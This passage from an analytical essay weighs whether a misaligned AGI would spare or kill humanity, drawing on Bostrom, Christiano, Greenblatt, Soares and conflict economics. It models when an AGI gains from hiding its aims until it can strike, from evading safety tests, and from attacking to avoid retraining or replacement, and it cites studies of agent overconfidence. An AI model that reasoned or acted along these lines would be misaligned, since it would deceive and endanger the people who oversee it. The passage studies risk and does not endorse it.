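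The host might have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions, and newcomers might have selfish and moral reasons to respect those norms. Bostrom illustrates the moral reasons with a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions all want the window open. The passenger may have a duty to leave it open even if he is strong enough to force it shut.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what the norms are and why it should comply. He expects it to comply if the reasons are selfish, but if they are moral, compliance may depend on whether it has moral motives. On this view, an early AGI could be more dangerous than a later one with the same selfish aims, because it would be able to break the norms before it understood how complying served those aims.

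Greater knowledge could also remove reasons to behave well. Bostrom notes that some selfish reasons for good behavior depend on uncertainty, and that a better-informed humanity might lose them. An AGI that behaved well because somebody might be watching could likewise lose that reason if it later concluded that nobody was.

The host might not take humanity's side either. Bostrom suggests that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth could itself violate cosmic norms. He adds that if most of the host were misaligned AIs that happened to share a goal, they might prefer humans to fail at alignment and produce another AI like them.

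### Whether humans would count

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* doubted that humans would be among the parties such norms protect. The usual reason to be nice to others is so that they will be nice in return, but this reason is weaker for an agent that others can hardly threaten. Humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or they might have disqualified themselves by how they treat animals, in which case others could treat them as cheats. The reviewer was also unconvinced by the mathematics, because searching for proofs is impractical and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple programs like FairBot.

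A reader of Critch's later essay raised a similar doubt by asking which of grass, ants, chickens and chimpanzees humans really coordinate with. Norms make obvious sense between parties whose power differs by a few orders of magnitude, but it is less clear why they would stop something vastly stronger from trampling something weaker.

Critch's best answer is that norms could work like insurance. Any being might one day become powerless, so most would want a rule against mercilessly exploiting the powerless, and would expect others to want it too. He is less sure of this norm than of one against stealing, and he doesn't know how many civilizations would obey it. An AGI that had just taken over a planet might also think its own risk of becoming powerless was too small to insure against.

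Nobody has observed another civilization or its norms, so the whole argument depends on guesses about what unfamiliar minds would conclude. It might give a far-sighted AGI a reason to spare people, but it gives very little reason to one that is uncooperative and impatient.

### What sparing humans would cost

An AGI able to settle distant galaxies would have so much to gain elsewhere that it would give up very little by sparing Earth's inhabitants. The argument from slight concern starts from this observation, and it doesn't depend on other civilizations.

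Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, made this argument in the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*. He accepted that an AI expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people incidentally. To avoid this, the AI would have to slow down, and he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He estimated that the AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually use.

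Simple geometry gives a similar figure. Space is expanding, so even a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the fraction of reachable space that an AI loses by waiting is roughly

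3 × (delay in years) / (16 billion).

An AI would lose about one part in 5 billion by delaying a year, and about one part in 64 billion by delaying a month. It would lose a trillionth after about two days and a billionth after more than five years.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached similar estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He imagines an AI that builds at full speed until it can make shelters for everyone, pauses while it moves people into them, then continues. He thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. Leaving Earth's environment intact would take longer, perhaps up to a year, but the AI would still probably lose less than a billionth of the total. If it scanned people's brains and ran them as software, it might lose about a trillionth. Giving the survivors a star later would add almost nothing, because most of the loss comes from the initial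 delay.

Christiano compared this with what people already spend on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000. Most societies would pay much more than that to protect the environment or to show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI that cared this little about humanity could easily spare the resources to keep it alive.

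These figures apply to an AI that is patient, competent and secure in its power. Greenblatt makes exceptions for impatient or mistake-prone AIs, the kind in this scenario.

### Where slight concern might come from

Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Nate Soares points out that horses that are no longer useful survive because some people like having them. He agrees that an AI with similar feelings about humans would let them live. But he thinks making a very capable AI care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts as it reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

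Christiano and Greenblatt think AIs could easily end up with a little concern for humans even if no one manages to instill it. Christiano expects AIs to form their preferences in a messy way, and sees many ways a mind could come to care somewhat about the civilization that created it. Greenblatt notes that humans give some weight to what other intelligent beings want, even though this might look like a very narrow target among all the aims a mind could have.

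A critic replied that this was generalizing from one example. Humans evolved in groups whose members had to live with each other, and an AI might learn nothing comparable. But the AIs that people build learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are not random samples from all possible minds. Slight concern is therefore more plausible in them than in an arbitrary alien, though it might not survive further training or self-modification.

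An AI's faint preferences could also harm humans. One reader of Greenblatt's notes observed that if such preferences can decide what happens to Earth, the AI might also slightly prefer to make the planet more beautiful or fill it with some other kind of intelligent life. Greenblatt replied that an AI could wreck the planet and still keep its people alive elsewhere using few resources. This would help only if the AI also cared about the people.

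### A billionth of the cosmos is still a lot

An AI might like having humans around and still prefer a tiny fraction of the reachable stars, because even a tiny fraction could be a lot of stars. If a billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of them is one galaxy, with roughly a hundred billion stars, and a trillionth is roughly a hundred million stars.

The reader who raised this objection illustrated it with buying fruit. If peaches and apples cost the same, somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples, unless they get tired of peaches or enjoy variety. An AI that judged each galaxy the same way would never choose one that came with living humans, however many galaxies it had.

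Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of caring in mind. Suppose an AI could have N galaxies but would lose a fraction f of them by sparing humanity. If it values humanity as much as a fixed number of galaxies, h, it spares people only when h > f × N, so a larger universe makes survival less likely. If it is instead willing to give up a fixed share, s, of whatever it has, it spares people when s > f, whatever the size of the universe.

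People often refuse to kill even when they would gain from it. Greenblatt thinks that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not share this reluctance. Some of his critics think a highly capable mind would almost certainly be that kind of AI, because a tendency to ignore large numbers would hinder it in other tasks. But a mind can refuse to kill for gain without ignoring large numbers, just as a person can know exactly how much an inheritance is worth and still not murder for it.

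Sparing humans would take very little, so it would be easy for an AI with the right kind of slight concern. But this does not show how likely an AI is to have that kind of concern.

### Could someone else pay?

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if another party made it worthwhile. Christiano suggests people would trade much more than a billionth of a universe for their own survival. In possible worlds where people kept control of AI, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A real AI could not be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

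Sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources that even a small chance of a reward might be reason enough to do it. If it takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and the reward is worth a thousandth of them, the AI should spare humans as long as it sees more than a one-in-a-million chance of being rewarded. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and notes that it appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

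Soares replied that decision theory would not save humanity. He accepts that advanced agents might cooperate without contact, but only where one side's choice depends on what the other will do. A rational player of the prisoner's dilemma defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing either way. Soares thinks people who build an AI they don't understand are in the rock's position. Because they cannot tell an AI that would later share the universe from one that would not, they would have built either, so the AI gains nothing by being one that shares.

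Soares applies this even to a single star system, which he puts at about one part in 10^24 of the reachable resources. A superintelligence would keep the star for itself if it were sufficiently certain that its makers' decision had not depended on its generosity. It would need to be about as certain as we are that a coin won't land heads eighty times in a row, and Soares thinks it could reach that certainty by studying how humans actually made the decision.

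He is also skeptical that the prospect of rewards from simulators would lead an AI to spare humans. Simulators might just as well reward an AI for building giant gold obelisks, or for being good at achieving its own aims. He sees no reason to think that enough of them would care about humanity to outbid everyone who wanted something else.

Soares makes a strong case that a general spirit of cooperation would not require an AI to give its makers half the universe. His case is weaker against the idea that a much smaller reward could persuade it to spare humans, because the reward could come from someone other than its makers, and he grants that friendly aliens might buy stored copies of human minds. Such an offer would still not influence an immature AGI that never thought about simulators or distant aliens, or that discounted their rewards to zero.

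### What slight concern might preserve

An AI with a faint interest in humanity could satisfy it without keeping people alive in their own homes, and the alternatives may take fewer resources. Soares thinks an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, and build an improved imitation of them. He compares this to people who preserve nature but remove the suffering of wild animals, which leaves something quite different from nature. Another commenter gave the example of a plush toy, which can satisfy some of the desire for a pet.

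An AI could also store scans of people's brains in case an alien civilization wanted to buy them. Greenblatt counts scanning people without their consent as death unless they would accept it on reflection, and he agrees that copies nobody runs are dead. He expects that an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so, since running them would take very few resources. Many people would say that a running copy is not the same person who was scanned.

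Survivors with their original bodies might live in shelters or something like a zoo. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that slight support for human welfare could keep humanity alive, but with only a tiny part of the resources it might otherwise have had. Many people who worry about AI would still consider that a catastrophe.

### Concern before the AGI has won

All of these estimates assume that humans can no longer endanger the AI. Before that point, sparing them could set it back far more than a short delay would. If leaving people alive raised an AGI's chance of defeat by one percentage point, it would give up about a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain. That is ten million times as much as a billionth, and far more than slight concern for humans would lead it to accept.

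Christiano therefore thinks it is especially plausible that a weak AI would kill most people to win a conflict. He also worries about several powerful AIs fighting each other. A delay of a few days would barely change the total resources they can collect, but it could make one of them lose the war, so even an AI that cared slightly about people might take the resources people need to live.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise places the remaining risk of extinction in the transitional period, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. An early AGI would act in that period, so it could have the same faint concern for humanity as a later superintelligence and still kill everyone, because it would not yet have enough of an advantage to spare them safely.

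## The case that foresight makes a misaligned AGI more dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at MIRI think that the better a misaligned AGI is at working towards distant results, the harder it will be to stop. Their view contrasts with the earlier arguments that maturity would make an AGI less dangerous, because a patient AGI would have more to gain from trade and a wiser one might see more reasons to hold back.

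### Planning and wanting

MIRI's *The Problem*, an overview of the institute's views, holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behavior. MIRI calls behavior goal-oriented if a system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not the system has desires or emotions like a person's. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which changes its plan when its opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does.

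In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argues that long projects run into surprises, so a system that finishes them must find a way round each obstacle and return to the same target. He calls this persistence "wanting", using the word only to describe behaviour. Borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, he writes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

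People can be obstacles too, since they may try to switch an AI off or retrain it. MIRI argues that an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill will treat a person in its path much as it treats a wall. MIRI accepts that this may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people, but it becomes an enormous problem once the AI can foresee and get round their attempts to stop it.

Soares adds that the target may differ from the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control.

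The argument is strong on planning horizon but weaker on patience. A system that completes a six-month project has to keep pursuing its goal for six months, but it need not give any weight to what happens afterward. Stockfish, for example, plays persistently for checkmate without taking the next game into account.

Some critics of Soares's essay doubted that the system must hold even the six-month target. If people rated its work every hour by how useful it looked for the project, the system might learn to please the rater every hour, and the project might still get done. Other systems might plan well for whatever goal a user names and drop it when the user names another. A later review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* added that an AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and that integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

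These are reasons to think that developers could build a safe, capable planner. They are less reassuring once an AGI is misaligned and cares about the distant future. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an otherwise critical reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book agrees that it would be "game over" if people built a superintelligence that could make and carry out long-term plans and had no particular preference for human happiness.

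### Why an indifferent AGI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons why an AI merely indifferent to people would destroy them.

One reason an AI might destroy the biosphere is that living things store energy. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square meter of sunlight provides in a day. An AI could use that energy to design its technology sooner or launch faster spacecraft, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. The gain would be tiny, because Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. Ten days of sunlight over the whole planet equals less than a thousandth of a second of the sun's total output. Soares replies that the AI can harvest both the sun and the biosphere, as long as each yields more energy than it takes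 to harvest.

An AI could kill everyone by harvesting the sun, even if it never touched Earth. If it surrounded the sun with energy collectors (a structure called a Dyson sphere) or took the sun apart, Earth would freeze.

Christiano thinks pollution from the AI's expanding industry is a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. MIRI makes a similar argument. It expects self-replicating machines to multiply exponentially, and thinks their waste and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

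Soares's remaining reason is that people who have built one superintelligence can build another. People alone might be unable to compete with the first, but a second AI with different goals could. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to catch every secret attempt to build a rival. This gives an AI a reason to kill even people whose land and energy it doesn't want.

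One commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that this would not take much energy compared with keeping the person alive. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely by using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Both replies depend on the AI already having a civilization of its own, and an early AGI running on a few rented servers would have no guards to assign.

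Soares also doesn't expect people to survive by being useful to an AI. He thinks people still keep cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat, the number of cows may collapse. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise take people apart and use their atoms to make a better trading partner.

Only some of these dangers grow with foresight. The argument about rivals depends heavily on it, because the AGI must anticipate a competitor that does not yet exist and care about what that competitor would later take. Burning the biosphere to reach more galaxies makes sense only for an extremely patient AGI. The danger from pollution requires neither foresight nor patience. Christiano even lists a high discount rate among the reasons an AI might kill people, since an impatient AI would be less willing to slow its expansion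 for their sake.

### Why a patient AGI might wait

A far-sighted AGI that wanted to get rid of people might not try at the first opportunity. MIRI points out that even fairly unintelligent humans know how to behave well until they get a chance to seize power. It expects a hostile superintelligence to remain undetected, or make itself indispensable, until it can strike decisively.

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a much longer wait. Because an AI does not age, it could spend decades working its way into power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains. People would hand over more and more decisions for convenience. By the time the AI acted openly, they would have little ability to resist.

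How long an AGI should wait depends on its patience and on how quickly its odds improve. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attack today has a 50 percent chance of success, and that five years of preparation would raise this to 95 percent. If a failed attack is worth nothing, waiting is better when

0.95 × δ⁵ > 0.5,

which requires a δ above about 0.88 a year. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that the developers replace the AGI before it is ready, it needs a δ of about 0.98.

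An AGI could use the time to prepare several attacks, and MIRI notes that only one has to work. If five attempts each had a 30 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83 percent of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which favors the AGI, because the same flaw might ruin all five, or people might discover one and start looking for the others.

Waiting would make the AGI more dangerous partly because people would get no useful warning. MIRI compares safety testing to trying to find out whether somebody would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. An AGI with no real chance of taking over might behave well in every test, whatever it would do if it had a better chance.

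But during a long wait, people might learn to read an AGI's aims directly, or build trustworthy systems strong enough to contain it. Yampolskiy's scenario requires people to grow more dependent on the AI without getting much better at understanding it. If their understanding improved quickly, an AGI that waited would miss its best chance to act.

### When one side can eliminate the other

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience supports cooperation because a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. Patience can have the opposite effect when one player can eliminate the other.

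The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose peace gives an AGI 3 points a round. An attack costs it 10 points once. With a probability of 0.8 the attack succeeds, and the AGI then gets 5 points a round for ever, starting at once. Otherwise it gets nothing. On average, then, an attack brings in 0.8 × 5 = 4 points a round, and its total value is

−10 + 4 / (1 − δ).

Peace is worth 3 / (1 − δ). The attack is worth more when 1 / (1 − δ) is greater than 10, that is, when δ is above 0.9.

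| δ per round | Value of peace | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 390 |

The attack earns an average of one more point a round than peace does, so it takes a long time to make up the initial loss of 10 points. Only a patient AGI will find that worthwhile. An AGI with a δ of 0.95 attacks here, though it would have cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold was 0.5.

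Economists found this effect in models of human conflict long before anyone applied it to AGI. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that the outcome can be more wasteful when two sides value the future more. The waste also rises when resources can grow faster and when conflict is more effective, and both could well be true of a world with AGI. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explained how war can be rational even when neither side misjudges the other. If winning now makes a side stronger later, the rewards of war compound, and a side that settles peacefully gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

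The clearest version of the argument comes from McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*. Two sides compete in every round for a prize worth Y. To hold their positions, they must spend e₁ and e₂ on arms each round, even in peacetime. They can agree on how to divide the prize, but they can't make a binding agreement to disarm. A war destroys a fraction d of one round's prize. The loser can never fight again, so the winner gets the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms. A settlement that both sides prefer to war exists only if

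d × Y ≥ (e₁ + e₂) × δ / (1 − δ).

The left side is what the war would destroy, and the right side is the present value of all the arms spending that the war would make unnecessary. As δ approaches 1, the right side grows without limit, so rivals who are patient enough always fight.

McBride and Skaperdas tested the idea on 72 students in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. The prize was 100 points, each student spent 30 points on arms, and a fight destroyed another 30. The students in each pair chose once whether to split the prize or fight for it. If both chose to split, each received 20 points in every round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and received nothing in later ones.

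The experimenters couldn't change how patient the students were, so they varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. With no chance of another round, splitting was worth 20 points on average and fighting 5. With a 50 percent chance, splitting was worth 40 and fighting 55. With a 75 percent chance, the figures were 80 and 155.

The students fought much more often when the game might continue. They fought about equally often when the chance of continuing was 50 percent and when it was 75 percent, which fits the theory, because fighting had the higher average payoff in both cases. Forty of the 72 followed the predicted pattern, fighting more, and never less, as the expected future grew longer. Five never fought. The experiment shows that many people understand the logic and act on it when the stakes are a few dollars, but it is much weaker evidence about what they, or an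 AGI, would do when fighting means killing.

The model may also help explain some real wars. McBride and Skaperdas note that the First World War continued after trench warfare had shown both sides that neither could win quickly. Since 1945, civil wars have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough for each side to learn much about the other's strength. A patient AGI might have a good reason not to settle with humans if it had to keep spending resources on guarding against them forever, although Barnett sees no good reason why the two would be unable to reach a settlement.

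### What the result depends on

In the numerical illustration, let p be the chance that the attack succeeds, W the AGI's income per round after victory, R its income in peace and C the cost of attacking. The AGI does better by attacking when

p × W − R > C × (1 − δ).

If the attack's chance of success is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the AGI attacks only if its δ is above 0.95. At 0.6 or below, it doesn't attack however patient it is, because an attack yields no more per round than peace. Patience also isn't enough to make it attack if people can make peace worth 4 points a round instead of 3. A patient AGI is therefore dangerous mainly when an attack is likely to succeed and the gains from peace are limited.

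An AGI that still needs people to run its power plants might get only 3.5 points a round after victory. With a 0.8 chance of success, attacking would average 2.8 points a round, and the AGI would keep the peace no matter how patient it was. Once it had built robots to run the plants, victory might bring 5 points a round, and attacking would become attractive. A far-sighted AGI might keep the peace for years while it built those robots.

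How much the AGI loses by attacking matters just as much. If it loses 20 points, the threshold rises to 0.95. If it loses less than 1 point, even an AGI that cares only about the current round will attack. So patience makes war more likely only when the loss is large enough to deter an impatient AGI.

The risk of rivals, which worries Soares, makes an AGI more likely to attack. An AGI with a δ of 0.85 would normally keep the peace, because peace is worth 20 points to it and attacking is worth about 17. But suppose each round of peace carries a 10 percent chance that people build a rival that takes everything, and a successful attack would remove this risk. The value of peace then falls to about 13, so the AGI attacks.

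If the AGI guarded against people instead of going to war with them, its precautions would correspond to arms spending in McBride and Skaperdas's model. Suppose a war would destroy 30 percent of one year's output. If the two sides' precautions against each other use up 1 percent of output a year, a settlement is possible up to a discount factor (δ) of about 0.97. If they use up 0.1 percent, the limit rises to about 0.997. Reducing the output spent on precautions would therefore make peace attractive to a much more patient AGI, though never to an infinitely patient one.

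### Conflict without destruction

In *Defending Alignment* (2025), Rory Svarc argued that even an AGI that had serious conflicts with people might not destroy them. He was replying to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had argued that an extremely powerful AI might destroy humanity because its goals would conflict with human goals and power would help it achieve its own.

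Svarc compares AIs to countries, which pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict. These traits alone give little reason to expect countries to destroy humanity. A convincing case would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of leaders likely to use them, and Svarc thinks the case against AI needs a similar one.

Like Carlsmith, Svarc thinks instrumental convergence is not enough to show that AIs would destroy humanity. One would also have to show that, for many plausible goals, the best way for an AI to get what it wanted overall was to seek power even if doing so destroyed humanity. Svarc finds this much harder to believe than instrumental convergence itself. A capable AI might have many goals, and they might include avoiding violence or deferring to people.

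Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to both points, and say they meant only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds. But they doubt that the comparison with countries is reassuring. Countries deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, and humans may be unable to do much damage to a vastly more powerful AI. They are also considering thousands of years, and think countries might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction in that time. They add that treating AIs badly would give AIs more reason to seize power, much as in Salib and Goldstein's model.

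Svarc is right that a conflict of aims does not show that extinction would follow. The elimination model supplies part of the mechanism he asks for by showing what a patient AGI could gain from a decisive war, but it does not explain why the AGI would then kill the survivors. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the loser only has to become unable to fight again. The Allies in the Second World War wanted to stop Germany and Japan from recovering and threatening them, and did so by occupying and disarming both countries, without killing their populations.

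Cappelen and colleagues think an AI competing with people for resources might not stop at pushing them down to bare subsistence, because the same motive could lead it to push them below that level. One possible answer is that a disarmed population living on very little would hardly be worth the trouble of killing. That answer holds only if the AGI can keep people disarmed, which would take soldiers, machines or reliable surveillance in every country. An early AGI might be able to release a pathogen without having any of these.

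## The case that an immature AGI would strike first

An early AGI too weak to keep people disarmed might see killing them as its only way to stop them from switching it off or building something stronger. It might also have to act before it understood much about the consequences.

### Dangerous abilities before self-improvement

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares argues that if the first AGI's mind is a complicated jumble, it might work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself. Many arguments about AI risk assume instead that an AGI would first redesign itself, use its greater intelligence to do so again, and become a superintelligence before it threatened anyone. Soares still thinks self-improvement could well play an important early role.

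*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* starts from this remark. It compares an early AGI to a colony of emulated human minds (software copies of people's brains) that all have the same values. The copies might coordinate extremely well and could run fast and in large numbers. Running them might take much less computing power than training a smarter successor, so an escaped AGI could perhaps run a colony long before it could improve itself. The essay's guess is that such a colony could develop a technology that kills everyone.

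A reader objected that a perfectly coordinated population of very fast minds is already a superintelligence, and that the first human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person. The point about speed now looks weak. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents for a single cybersecurity test in 2026, according to Senate testimony reported in Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The point about coordination has held up better, since only about 1,200 of those agents joined a shared message board.

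Another reader argued that an AGI with the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical person could plausibly kill everyone without copying or improving itself. History is little reassurance, because hardly anyone with those talents has patiently tried to wipe out humanity. Some have tried to wipe out part of it, and a few succeeded. But this hypothetical AGI is patient and methodical, so it is a poor model of an immature one.

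Yrimon's *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* describes two abilities that an AGI would gain on the way to superintelligence. The first is being able to "get away with murder", meaning to take important forbidden actions without getting caught. Training punishes only bad behavior that somebody notices, so a model may learn that the rules apply only when people are watching. The second is being able to solve the alignment problem for its own successors, so that a smarter version would keep its aims. An AGI with only the first ability would have as much to fear from a stronger AGI as people do. Yrimon expects that it might make desperate attempts to stop one from being released, even with little hope of success.

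None of this requires good judgment. An AGI trained in the skills customers pay for could become lethal well before it took seriously the reasons for restraint that Critch and Bostrom describe.

To strike first, an immature AGI would still need an aim that persisted from one conversation to the next. Yrimon sees no particular reason to expect this soon, and thinks early AGIs could be "weak willed geniuses" that go along with whatever each user wants. People could then use some copies of an AGI to guard against the others. The danger grows if developers give the copies a shared memory, let them delegate work to each other, or train them on longer tasks.

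### Why a weaker AGI might kill more people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that a takeover by weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people. Even after winning, a weak AI might kill most of the survivors because they could still threaten it. Earlier failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

A reader of his notes thought that killing people to secure a takeover was by far the most plausible route to extinction. An AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to maintain its infrastructure, it could remove most of those dangers at once with an engineered virus. Human coup leaders usually avoid massacres because they want people to rule over, but an AI would not need any.

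Greenblatt wasn't convinced. He thinks coups are often bloodless because that suits the plotters, and he expects the same of many AI takeovers. If an AI was gaining power steadily, killing large numbers of people would only provoke a stronger response, and the AI might want some of them as allies. If AIs take over and their industrial expansion doesn't wipe people out, he puts the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction at 5 percent.

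His reply works best for an AI that can safely wait while its position improves. An early AGI might act sooner because it was impatient, had misjudged its situation, faced imminent replacement by its developers, or was racing other AIs.

### Impatience

Even a far-sighted AGI might be too impatient to spare people out of slight concern. If it delays its plans by a month to move them to safety, everything it values arrives a month late, which costs it a fraction

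1 − δ^(1/12)

of the total, where δ is its yearly discount factor. With a δ of 0.5, it loses about 5.6 percent. With a δ of 0.9, it loses about 0.9 percent. Even with a δ of 0.999, it loses about one part in 12,000, which is more than 80,000 times a billionth. To keep the loss down to a billionth, it would need a δ of about 0.99999999.

The estimate that sparing humanity would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources applies only to an AI with almost perfect patience. An AGI that cared about the future as much as an unusually prudent person does would need a much stronger motive to slow down.

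This explains why an impatient AGI might not hold back once it was winning, but not why it would attack in the first place. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience make takeover less likely. In the elimination model from the previous section, an AGI with a δ of 0.5 per round also attacks only if it would lose very little by doing so.

### Error

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI considering a takeover can judge its chances reasonably well, though he allows that one could drop this assumption. An immature AGI might judge its chances badly.

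Suppose an AGI has a δ of 0.95, so that peace is worth 60 points to it in the elimination model. It believes an attack has a 0.8 chance of success, which makes attacking worth 70 points, so it attacks. If the true chance is 0.6, attacking is worth only 50. The AGI has made a mistake by its own standards, but the attack is still more likely than not to succeed. In this example, any estimate above 0.7 would lead it to make the same mistake.

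AI systems tend to overestimate their chances. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on three models, then asked other agents built on the same models how likely each solution was to work.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
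| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An AGI that made the same error as GPT-5.2-Codex would value the attack at 63 points when it was worth 25. Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but didn't remove it.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and could turn any contract down. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had an even chance of succeeding at each one. Every model remained overconfident even after repeated failures, though Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and earned more as a result. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were wrong, much like the AGI's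 in the example.

Newer models have similar trouble. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that involve acting through a body in a physical or simulated setting. The models generally predicted near-complete success before they started, and later overestimated how much they had finished by 10.6 to 22 percentage points. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that training modestly improved an agent's ability to predict at the outset which tasks it would complete. Its score rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

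Programming mistakes are weak evidence about how an AGI would judge a war. Many of the models Barkan and colleagues tested were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence made them turn down many contracts. An AGI with the same caution might keep the peace even if it thought it was slightly more likely to win a war than lose it.

An AGI could also estimate its chance of success correctly but overestimate the benefits of victory. Suppose its chance of success really is 0.8, and it expects 5 points a round after victory. It gets only 3.5, because the attack killed the people who ran its power plants. It expected 70 points from attacking, but such an attack yields 46 on average, less than the 60 that peace would have brought. For humanity, this is a worse error than overconfidence about the odds, because it makes the AGI more willing to attack without making the attack any more likely to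 fail.

Greenblatt suggests that an AI might care slightly about keeping people alive but never get around to doing it. Human organizations are bad at carrying out tiny tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work, and a powerful AI might be too. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely.

### Replacement

An AGI that expects its developer to retrain it or replace it with a newer model has less to gain from peace. In the elimination model, an AGI with a δ of 0.8 values peace at 15 points and attacking at 10, so it keeps the peace. Now suppose that after each round the developer might replace it with an AGI that has different aims.

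| Chance of replacement after each round | Value of peace | Value of attacking if victory ends the risk | Value of attacking if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 10 | −0.9 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 10 | −4.1 |

With a 60 percent chance of replacement, peace is worth 3 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.4), or about 4.4. If winning would end the risk, the AGI does better by attacking whenever the chance of replacement is above 12.5 percent, but if it would face the same risk after winning, it keeps the peace.

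The threat of replacement also makes attacks that will probably fail more attractive. Suppose the only downside of attacking is the income the AGI loses if it fails. This AGI would need at least a 60 percent chance of success to attack if it faced no threat of replacement, but only about 18 percent if it had a 60 percent chance of being replaced after each round. This is the kind of desperate attempt that yrimon has in mind.

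The effect is greatest on an AGI with some patience. With the usual 10-point penalty for attacking, an AGI with a δ below about 0.69 never attacks in this model, even if it is certain to be replaced, because attacking is worth less to it than the 3 points from one more round of peace.

An AGI might also expect its successor to share its aims. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that a model confident that it could align its successors with itself might do that instead of attempting a takeover. In the example with a 60 percent chance of replacement, the AGI would not strike first if it thought the successor had at least an 80 percent chance of sharing its aims. One of yrimon's readers doubted that an AGI would worry about its successor's aims. An assistant trained to finish whatever task it is given might help build a smarter version of itself without checking whether that version would want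 the same things.

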